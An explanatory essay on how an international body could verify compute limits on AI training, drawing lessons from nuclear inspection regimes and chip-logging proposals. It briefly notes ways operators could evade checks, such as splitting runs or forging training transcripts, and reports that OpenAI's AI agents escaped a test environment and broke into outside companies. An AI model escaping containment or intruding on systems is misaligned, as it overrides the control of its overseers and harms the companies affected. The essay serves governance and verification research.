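# Automated Verification of AI Agreements Without a Powerful International Authority

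## What would a body that only verifies do, and why is it proposed?

A verification body for artificial intelligence (AI) would be an international organisation that checks whether states keep an agreement about AI and reports its findings to them. It would have no police force, no authority over citizens and no power to punish states that broke the agreement. No such organisation exists yet. The idea borrows from arms control, where inspectors count missiles and measure nuclear material. It relies on the fact that the most advanced AI systems are developed on large clusters of specialised chips, which outsiders can find and measure much more easily than software.

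Verification means establishing whether a party keeps a rule. Enforcement means preventing or punishing a breach, whether through government sanctions or a chip that will not run. The proposal is for an international body to verify compliance but not enforce it.

### Why computing power can be checked

Developers create a modern AI model by training it, a process in which a program repeatedly makes predictions about a huge body of text, images or other data, measures its errors, and slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to reduce them. Each step is simple arithmetic, but the total amount is enormous, so companies link together thousands of AI chips, which are processors designed for data centres.

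People in the field call this computing power "compute". They measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and they compare clusters in H100-equivalents, one unit being the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The amount of compute in a run follows from a short formula:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

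An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and a well-run job might achieve 40 per cent of that. Ten thousand such chips would therefore pass 10^25 operations in about 29 days. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models exceed that total. Such a figure is called a compute threshold, meaning the amount of computation, or the number of chips, above which rules apply. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* treats thresholds as a useful proxy for deciding which systems need extra testing. However, better training methods achieve the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold slowly goes out of date.

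Code and ideas are hard to inspect because anyone can copy a program in seconds, and a person can carry a training method in their head. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* gives the standard account of why compute is different. Compute is detectable, because advanced training takes tens of thousands of chips, which nobody can buy or run unnoticed. It is excludable, because chips are physical goods that a supplier or government can withhold. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and measure their use. Finally, very few companies can make the chips or the tools for making them. BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?* puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the world's advanced chips at around 90 per cent, and notes that only the Dutch company ASML develops the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed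 to make them.

That last advantage may be temporary, because China is building its own chip industry. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described that industry in November 2026 as "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China completed a second supply chain, a verification body would also have to count chips from factories inside a state with its own reasons for secrecy.

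Chips have all of these properties only in large numbers. A dozen chips in an office are nearly as hard to find as a file on a laptop. A rule based on compute therefore misses small-scale work, and its inspectors don't need to look at ordinary people's computers.

### Rivals who race, or an authority nobody can remove

Companies and governments that would rather go slowly may race anyway, because each expects someone else to take the lead if it slows down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to the AI companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), experts say that no company can credibly slow down alone. They think the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to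 the same rules at the same time.

Verification can make cheating more likely to be detected in time, but other states have to impose the penalty. Suppose a state would gain g from a secret training run if nobody noticed in time, and lose c if others did, because they would retaliate or resume racing. Let p be the probability of timely detection. The expected gain from cheating exceeds the expected loss when (1 − p)g is greater than pc, or when p is less than g/(g + c). If g is three times c, detection has to succeed more than three times in four to deter cheating. If a government believes that winning the race is worth almost anything, no realistic p will be high enough.

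The alternative is an authority strong enough to compel everyone. The best-known argument for considering one comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

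Three features define the default condition. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everybody condemns. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people and governments have widely differing motives, and a few actors would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

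Bostrom argues that a general escape would require two capacities that the world lacks. The first is preventive policing that can stop any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act, with extremely high reliability, even when no punishment could deter them. The second is global governance that can secure cooperation between states on the gravest matters, even when they have strong incentives to defect or refuse to sign. As an example of what such policing might involve, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck, software classifies the wearer's activity in real time, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

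Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He treats it as one reason to build the panopticon or a world government, and the more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger that reason. He does not say whether, on balance, anyone should build either.

He also grants that the dangers are serious. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. If a pernicious ideology or special interest captured a world government, political progress might end for good, because no rival system would survive to show a better way. Even a surveillance system on standby risks what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". The hypothesis also does not require a legitimate institution, since one dominant superpower imposing its will in an emergency would do as well.

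Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the number of people who want to destroy civilisation is not fixed, and that totalitarian rule helps produce them. Gradually expanding surveillance could radicalise more people, whose existence would then justify more surveillance. Ćirković names the effect after a character in a Chinese novel, a scientist who turns against humanity because of the violence of the Cultural Revolution. He offers the novel as a scenario and does not measure how often this happens. He also concedes that an unlucky world might need something like the panopticon. Still, his objection identifies a gap in Bostrom's account, since Bostrom says little about where the destructive minority comes from.

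Most of the measures in Bostrom's article are meant to counter threats from individuals. He treats an AI race as a different kind of problem, and in a note he describes a leading developer who must choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody willing to take greater risks. That case involves a few large actors, and Bostrom finds it less clear how surveillance of a population would help, though he allows that it might make arms treaties easier to verify. So as long as frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips, an agreement can leave private citizens alone. If a few dozen chips were ever enough, the threat would again come from individuals, and the case for a body that only verifies would be much weaker.

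### Four tests of a narrow mandate

Under the proposed middle course, states would accept a limit on AI development and let a common body without general authority check compliance, but they would keep every decision about what to do next. Craig Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Bostrom allows for something similar when he recommends starting with partial, targeted measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely.

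Whether such a body stays harmless depends on its mandate, the authority states give it. A narrow mandate limits that authority in four ways.

| Test | A narrow answer | A wide answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the body see? | The number of chips in large clusters and the amount and type of work they do | Users' conversations, training data, the model itself |
| Whom does it cover? | Operators of clusters above the threshold, in every member state | Ordinary firms and individuals |
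| What may it do? | Receive declarations, check them, request access, report | Switch off chips, refuse licences, impose fines |
| Who can change its powers? | Member states, by an amendment that each must accept | The body's own staff, one powerful state, or whoever writes the software |

A body can pass one test and fail another. One that saw almost nothing but could shut down a country's data centres would be far more dangerous than one that saw a good deal but could only write reports. Coverage can be too narrow as well as too broad, since a body that inspected everyone except its most powerful member could not restrain that member. The last test applies to the design of the monitoring devices as well as to the agreement, because if the devices accept remote updates, whoever signs the updates can widen the mandate without a vote.

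Limiting what the body can see limits how sure it can be that nobody is cheating. Sceptics also expect a limited authority either to gather more power or to collapse at the first serious breach.

### An example agreement

Suppose a group of states, including the United States and China, agree to declare every AI training run above a compute threshold and to let a verification body check it. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, has suggested that these two countries would be enough to begin with. A company in one member state plans a 100-day training run on 30,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that comes to about 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold in this example.

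1. Declaration. Before the run begins, the state tells the body where the cluster is, how many chips it contains, how long the run will last and how many operations it will use.
2. Evidence. During the run, the operator keeps the records that the agreement specifies. They might include signed reports from the chips, data on the traffic between them, and electricity use.
3. Checking. The body compares the records with the declaration. If the site turns out to hold 60,000 chips, all busy for the full 100 days, they could have performed 2 × 10^26 operations, and half of that has no explanation. The company may have been serving customers with the other chips, but the body needs evidence of it.
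4. Request for access. The body asks the state for further records or a visit. The state can agree, offer some other proof, or refuse. The inspectors have no right to force their way in.
5. Report to states. The body tells all members whether the evidence fits the declaration, contradicts it, or leaves the matter open, and it records any refusal. The members then decide among themselves whether to negotiate, impose sanctions or leave the agreement.

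A company could split one large training run into several smaller ones, each below the threshold, so the agreement would have to say when separate runs count as one. It would also have to cover undeclared clusters. A state could comply in full and still train a dangerous model, because it has promised only to declare its large runs and submit them to checks.

### Where matters stood in late 2026

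People in the AI industry began openly asking for tools of this general kind in 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow frontier development. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies.

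A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, includes the full text with 1,224 signatures. The signers wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to pace progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and by 4 August it had more than 1,300 signers, according to US Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*.

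Signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but an early count put signers at only 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Their text mentions neither a verification body nor a compute threshold, so it is evidence of demand for some mechanism but not for any particular one. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI went further in a personal comment and called for "credible, verifiable international coordination". thezvi reports that opponents saw "international tyranny" even in the preparations. The signers' case for preparing early matches Bostrom's point that states can take decades to reach an agreement, while a new danger may give very little warning.

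Governments have made less progress. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but he described no way of checking this. Ten states, including the United States, India, Japan and the United Kingdom but not China, also signed a San Francisco Declaration that month. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*,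 describes it as an effort to prevent unauthorised transfer or misuse of the technology.

In early December 2026 there appeared to be no binding international agreement to verify how states use compute. Existing controls are national. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres.

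## What do earlier inspection regimes show about narrow mandates?

Arms control offers the closest precedents for a body that checks compliance and leaves enforcement to states, but successful examples are rare. This is puzzling because two rivals that arm to keep level with each other would both be better off if they agreed to stop. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse because the access that proves compliance also exposes things an enemy could exploit. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by allowing inspections.

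### A floor and a ceiling for openness

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B could arm in secret, and state A could respond by attacking B or by arming too. To avoid this, A offers B concessions in return for restraint and withdraws them if it catches B cheating. In each period, B's secret programme has a chance λ of succeeding. If it has not yet succeeded, monitoring has a chance τ of exposing it. The programme costs B an amount k. Let G be what B gains by ending up armed rather than caught and punished. Let S be the total value that the two sides save by having a deal, which is also the most that A can offer as a reward. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, B will keep its promise if

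[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward B could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. B loses the reward if monitoring exposes the programme, and also if the programme succeeds, because A then learns of the new weapons. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

Suppose S is 2, G is 8 and k is 0.1. If the programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitoring must have at least a 28 per cent chance of exposing it. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It rises to 69 per cent if the programme's chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, so the faster a state can arm, the more closely its rival needs to watch it.

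They also describe a maximum level of openness, the security requirement. As B opens up, A learns more about B's weaknesses, which would help A in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of openness, A would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. B can foresee this and refuses to open that far. If A needs a 69 per cent chance of detection and B is safe only when that chance is 50 per cent or lower, no schedule of inspections will satisfy both.

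Without this danger, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. A could monitor as thoroughly as it liked, and would notice B arming just as quickly as it would without a deal. The main obstacle is therefore what else the inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants, but a state could make bombs quickly and on a small scale at any of its military bases, so inspectors would need access to all of them.

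AI training has features of both. Large clusters are few and easy to spot, which helps inspectors. But the same chips also do ordinary commercial work, a training run lasts months rather than years, and a company's most valuable secret, the model, is on the machines they would want to check.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspectors, because shipyards built them in the open over several years and spies could count them. Limits on armies or aircraft would have required inspections, and the powers never agreed on any. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down. During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites could count missile silos. Iraq obstructed United Nations inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War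 because it feared, with some reason, that the United States would use them to help overthrow its government.

Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure does not show how much of the arming the trade-off caused. The evidence about Soviet thinking is also thinner than the evidence about American thinking. Still, the same worry appears in the records of very different governments.

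One possible solution is a third party that sees everything it needs to and reveals only whether a state has complied. The verification body in the example agreement would play this role. Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if each side believes that the third party will report honestly and that the other side has not infiltrated it.

### Ownership instead of inspection, 1946

In January 1946, a US government committee asked five consultants to study how the world might control atomic energy. Their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants started by trying to design an inspection system, but they unanimously concluded that inspection alone offered no prospect of security.

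Their main difficulty was that producing nuclear power and building a bomb involve many of the same steps. Inspectors would therefore have to follow uranium through every stage from the mine onward. A single plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to question employees of every rank and keep track of scientists, and probably students as well. They would also need to know as much as the people running the plant, since they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The board doubted that enough talented people would take such dreary work. It also expected constant inspection to increase the suspicions that drive states to start secret programmes.

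Almost none of this checking could have been automated in 1946. Inspectors would have read the instruments, gone through the accounts and judged the evidence themselves. They would have had no power to stop a government from running dangerous plants, and the board considered this the fatal weakness. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would carry out the dangerous activities itself and leave the rest to national governments and private researchers. The board wrote, in a passage reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, that removing national rivalry would make the problem "both hopeful and manageable". Inspection would still be vital, but much less of it would be needed. The Soviet Union rejected a later version of the plan, and no such authority was ever created.

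Only part of this argument applies to the example agreement. The board was considering a rule that let states run nuclear plants as long as they never used the product in weapons, so inspectors would have had to tell peaceful work from military work. The example agreement does not ban any kind of training, so its inspectors would not need to decide whether a model was dangerous. But the rivalry would continue, and the inspectors would have to keep up with a technology that changes faster than uranium processing did.

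### Three inspections or seven, 1963

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Distant instruments could record tremors from underground explosions, but seismologists could not always tell them from earthquakes. The Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some tremors whose cause was unclear, but the Soviet government worried that the inspectors would spy.

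The United States had once insisted on 12 to 20 inspections a year. It lowered its demand to 8 to 10, and then to 7, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered no more than 3. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) promised to accept any reasonable precaution against espionage on the way to a site, as long as the inspectors could confirm they had reached the right place. Khrushchev replied that he thought inspections were unnecessary and had offered a few only to reach an agreement.

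The two sides also discussed unmanned automatic seismic stations, nicknamed "black boxes". Khrushchev suggested three locations in the Soviet Union. Kennedy objected that all three lay outside the main earthquake zones, where stations would have been most useful for showing that a tremor was natural, and Khrushchev agreed to move two of them. By April the two sides were fairly close on the stations but still disagreed about visits. In February a Soviet negotiator had denied any scientific relationship between the number of visits and the number of events, according to the Department of State's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. He held that each country's own instruments were enough.

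Simple arithmetic suggests why science could not settle the number of visits. If 50 tremors a year remained unexplained, three visits would cover 6 per cent of them and seven would cover 14 per cent. If inspectors chose sites at random, a single secret test would probably escape inspection under either quota. Both quotas would have depended on picking out the most suspicious tremors, with help from spies and other intelligence. *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley's essay on arms control and AI, describes each number as a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

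In an April 1963 letter, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a quota of inspections spread over several years (Department of State, 1963). They also described a second deadlock, in which the Soviet side wanted to fix the number of inspections before discussing how they would work, and the Western side wanted to settle the procedures first. The treaty that the three countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors. Each government continued to judge the data from its own instruments, and nobody found out whether visiting inspectors would have kept to their limits.

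### Outside the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 came much closer to a working narrow mandate. It abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many were on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of, so both sides needed inspections. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and any place. As Coe and Vaynman recount, US officials later realised they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American factories.

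The solution was to watch what came out of a factory without going in. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Their first stages looked alike, but inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the second stage. It was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long in the SS-25, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

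From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors could live beside the plant and watch its exits day and night, for as long as 13 years. Equipment at the gate weighed and measured railcars large enough to hold a banned missile. An X-ray machine called CargoScan could show the length and diameter of a missile inside its canister. Eight times a year, the inspectors could have a canister opened. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for a banned American missile.

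The inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, further limited the inspectors. The host country could reject individual inspectors. It escorted those it admitted and examined their equipment on arrival to make sure it could do nothing unrelated to the inspection. If the two sides could not clear up an ambiguity during a visit, the inspectors recorded it in their report, and the two governments dealt with it afterward. However, the inspectors worked for their own government, so the treaty did not test whether rivals would trust a neutral body.

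In early 1990, Soviet officials objected to how CargoScan stored its data and to its safety procedures. On 1 March they refused to let the Americans scan a railcar carrying a missile. The railcar stood in a building under constant American observation for eight days, until the Soviet side announced that it would leave. The inspectors protested, took photographs and asked to have the missile canister opened, which the treaty entitled them to do. The Soviet officials agreed to open it, but two more missile-carrying railcars left that day without a scan.

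The inspectors could not hold the trains. The US secretary of state complained to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides agreed on changes to the procedures after five days of talks, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month. The machine produced the evidence, but its use depended on the two governments agreeing how to run it.

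### Standing bodies with cameras and sensors

Mutual inspection is fairly easy between two states but very hard to organise among a hundred. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47 per cent of the time, and these institutions used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

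The best-known institution of this kind is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must let it check that they use their nuclear material for peaceful purposes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes these checks, known as safeguards. A state declares its nuclear facilities and keeps accounts of the material in each one. Inspectors compare the accounts with the material on site, usually every one, three or twelve months depending on the material. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, while cameras and automatic counters record activity. Some cameras do not transmit a live picture, to protect the host's secrets.

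Inspectors don't have to measure everything. They measure many containers roughly, in case a state has removed a lot of material from a few, and a random sample precisely, in case it has removed a little from many. If a state has tampered with a tenth of the containers in a large store, a random sample of 22 has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 29 about a 95 per cent chance. The IAEA aims for a detection rate of 90 to 95 per cent for the most sensitive material. A bigger store requires only a slightly larger sample, which is one reason the agency could run its verification work in 2022 on about $150 million.

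Unlike the INF inspectors, the IAEA's staff work for an international body, which makes the first judgement. If the figures don't match, the agency asks the state to explain and may request further access. It reports serious cases to the United Nations, where governments decide how to respond. It can report a state because it is unable to confirm compliance, without proving that the state has diverted material. Baker finds that in practice it seems to save formal reports for cases with fairly clear evidence.

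Under its original agreements, the IAEA had very little power to look for facilities a state had not declared. After the Gulf War in 1991, it emerged that Iraq had come close to building a bomb, using secret buildings next to sites the IAEA was inspecting. The agency's mandate then grew in two ways. States negotiated an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places at 24 hours' notice. Each state must accept the protocol separately. The agency also concluded that its existing agreements gave it powers it had never used, such as taking environmental samples, and began to use them.

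The second kind of growth matters for a narrow AI mandate because it required no new treaty. A broadly worded agreement can contain powers that its members have forgotten or never noticed. Even with the Additional Protocol, the IAEA depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites. It can check a suspicion, but it has no comprehensive method of its own for searching a country.

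The organisation set up for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies more on automation. Its network of more than 300 monitoring facilities detects tremors, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. A data centre processes the signals and sends the raw data and its analysis to member states, which decide for themselves whether a nuclear explosion took place. A state that distrusts the centre can repeat the analysis. The sensors also narrow the mandate physically, because an instrument that measures vibrations in rock cannot reveal what a laboratory is designing.

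The treaty would also allow on-site inspections, but only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council approved. None has taken place under the treaty, because it has not entered into force. The sensor network still operates, because states can host sensors on their own land without a treaty in force.

### Which mandates had a real test

It is hard to know whether a narrow mandate will hold until someone has a reason to stretch or defy it. The mandate for gate monitoring at Votkinsk held in 1990, when the inspectors met a refusal, stayed within their rights and gained no new powers from the dispute. The INF Treaty itself later failed. By 2013 the United States suspected Russia of developing a banned missile, but the 13 years of gate monitoring had already ended.

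The INF Treaty's commission for disputes met in November 2016 and made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). Two years later, The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile at Heart of Nuclear* (2018) reported that Russia had refused to let Americans inspect the missile. The United States withdrew in 2019. American intelligence had apparently detected the violation, but that did not save the treaty. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, reaches a similar conclusion about several US-Soviet treaties. It finds that settling disputes has often depended on politics rather than technique, and above all on whether the parties still saw arms control as a way to protect their security.

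The IAEA's mandate grew after a highly visible failure. The largest expansion required each state's consent, which many states still have not given. This is closer to a controlled expansion than to a seizure of power, although the agency also reinterpreted its old agreements, which shows that the limits of its mandate were never entirely fixed.

The other records are weaker evidence that monitoring works than they seem. Baker finds that the strongest monitoring system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, but also that states have rarely tried to defeat one. No state is known to have attempted to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive IAEA safeguards. The safeguards may have deterred cheating, or states that wanted a bomb may have preferred to build it elsewhere. The Additional Protocol has been tested against only one suspected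 weapons programme, in Iran, where inspectors found traces of undeclared uranium but could not establish the details. The test-ban network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, but North Korea announced those tests and was not trying to hide them.

The Atomic Development Authority, the annual quotas discussed in 1963 and the test-ban organisation's inspections never came into operation, so they provide no evidence about whether an inspectorate would stay within its mandate. Under bilateral treaties that did operate, verification more often ended because a state walked away. Russia stopped taking part in the inspections and data exchanges of New START, the main treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, a year after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine*.

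### Would the same bargain work for AI?

Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, concludes with "qualified optimism" that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable obstacles to verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those states overcame in nuclear arms control. An AI agreement might require governments to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states have given the IAEA the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. New START inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that concealed the warheads' design. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting AI chips would be no higher than that of nuclear safeguards.

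The conclusion depends on secure, affordable methods of checking chips without exposing private data, and these methods still needed development when Baker wrote. Baker's standard of comparison is also generous, because it counts an obstacle as manageable if any one nuclear system overcame something at least as difficult, but an AI agreement would face all the obstacles together.

Baker also recommends starting with a limited system whose powers are flexible enough to close gaps quickly. This is a sensible response to the IAEA's experience before 1991, but it conflicts with the idea that only member states should be able to widen the mandate. The IAEA's reforms suggest a compromise. A majority vote was enough to approve some new technology for inspections, while access to new kinds of places needed ratification by each state. Ratification took years longer, and the expanded access still does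 not cover every country, because each government has to consent.

Daley raises a more basic objection. The agreement in *Proving the Negative* is very similar to the example agreement, with the United States and China as its only members and a joint secretariat to check the records. Daley accepts that arms control offers useful lessons about observation and secrecy, but doubts that the strategic situation is the same. Some nuclear treaties rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability. Each superpower could destroy the other, so a modest amount of cheating would not have decided a war. If a lead in AI could produce a lasting monopoly, the leading country would have little reason to give its rival early warning. (Daley also argues that better tools for analysing evidence would expose more secrets.)

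The history weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted inspections even though they had no parity with the five recognised nuclear powers. But those states were promising not to enter a race, whereas the example agreement needs the cooperation of the two countries leading one. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a rival can persuade the leader to hold back by offering concessions, because a deal spares both sides a conflict, but only if monitoring can be thorough enough without exposing too much. Even then, the leader has to believe that the concessions will continue and are worth as much as the lead. Daley thinks a deal to exchange warnings is plausible when neither government is sure that it can turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one. Inspection technology can't determine whether Washington and Beijing see their position that way.

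Andersson Sundén and colleagues also identify practical differences. They estimate that inspectors at the main international agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The 1946 board worried about recruiting inspectors for dull work, and an AI agency would also have to compete for staff with the companies it inspected. The rules for inspecting chemical weapons have stayed largely the same since 1997, but AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would need to revise their methods continually.

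The INF negotiators also had a simple physical sign to work with, because a missile's length showed whether the treaty banned it, and inspectors could measure that from outside the canister. A cluster training a model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. For the example agreement to work similarly, engineers would have to find a measurement that shows how large a training run is without revealing the model.

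## How could declared AI training be checked without revealing the model?

Researchers have proposed checking declared training by repeating small parts of it, because no instrument can assess a training run from outside the way inspectors could identify a missile by measuring it. The operator of a cluster would keep a full record of what its chips did and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of it that does not reveal its contents. Inspectors would later choose parts of the record at random, and computers in a secured building would repeat that work. Little more than the result of the check would leave the building.

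The training run in the example agreement uses 30,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days and performs about 10^26 operations. Its most valuable product is the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the inspectors must have no way to copy them. The company will also want to protect its training data and code.

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can reconstruct a large file from its hash. An operator that hands over a hash has therefore committed itself to a file without showing it. If inspectors later ask for the file, a doctored version will not match the hash.

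### Traces on the chips

The idea goes back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The chips' firmware, the built-in software that controls their basic functions, would pause each chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights held in that chip's memory. The operator would keep the copy, and the firmware would store only a hash of it, in a place that nothing else could write to. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just beforehand.

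Inspectors would then choose chips at random from a register of chip ownership. They could visit the data centre, or the operator could remove the storage drives and send the chips to a neutral site. The inspectors would check each serial number, look for physical tampering and read the stored hashes. For every hash, the operator would have to produce a training transcript containing the settings of the run, the data in the order the model received it, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

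Inspectors don't need to examine every chip, because one incriminating chip is enough. If a forbidden run uses a share f of the chips and inspectors sample s of them at random, then

chance of sampling at least one chip from the run = 1 − (1 − f)^s

Suppose a company owns 600,000 chips and secretly uses 30,000 of them, or 5 per cent, for a forbidden run. Each chip that inspectors pick at random has a 95 per cent chance of not being part of the run. The chance that 90 picks all miss is 0.95^90, or about 1 per cent, so a sample of 90 has about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one chip from the run. If the company owned twice as many chips, the same run would occupy only 2.5 per cent of them, and the inspectors would need 182 picks for the same chance of finding it.

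This formula assumes that every chip in the run holds a usable log. Shavit's full version allows for chips that took no snapshot. If chips take one snapshot every ten days on average, about 5 per cent will have none after 30 days, which raises the required sample from 90 chips to about 95. A snapshot from early in a run also cannot prove that the run crossed the threshold, since the operator might have stopped before reaching it. Shavit therefore promises to catch only runs that reach twice the threshold.

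Inspectors would need to examine surprisingly few chips to catch large runs. For a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, they would need to examine 60 chips a year from an owner of 100,000, or about 6,000 a year from an owner of 10 million. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10^25 operations across a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

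The arithmetic is the most secure part of the scheme. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for the firmware to tell the difference, so some chips would have to be exempt at first. The logs can be trusted only as far as the chips that keep them. Above all, an operator might invent a transcript that fits the stored hash but describes a different run. Shavit left this problem to later researchers, and it is still unsolved.

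### Declared and undeclared work

In 2025 Baker, who had earlier studied the nuclear precedents, returned to the subject with a larger team. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the inspectors' task into four questions:

1. Did the cluster really do the work that the operator declared?
2. Does that work obey the rules?
3. Did the same cluster do any other large job that the operator left out?
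4. Does the state have clusters that it never declared at all?

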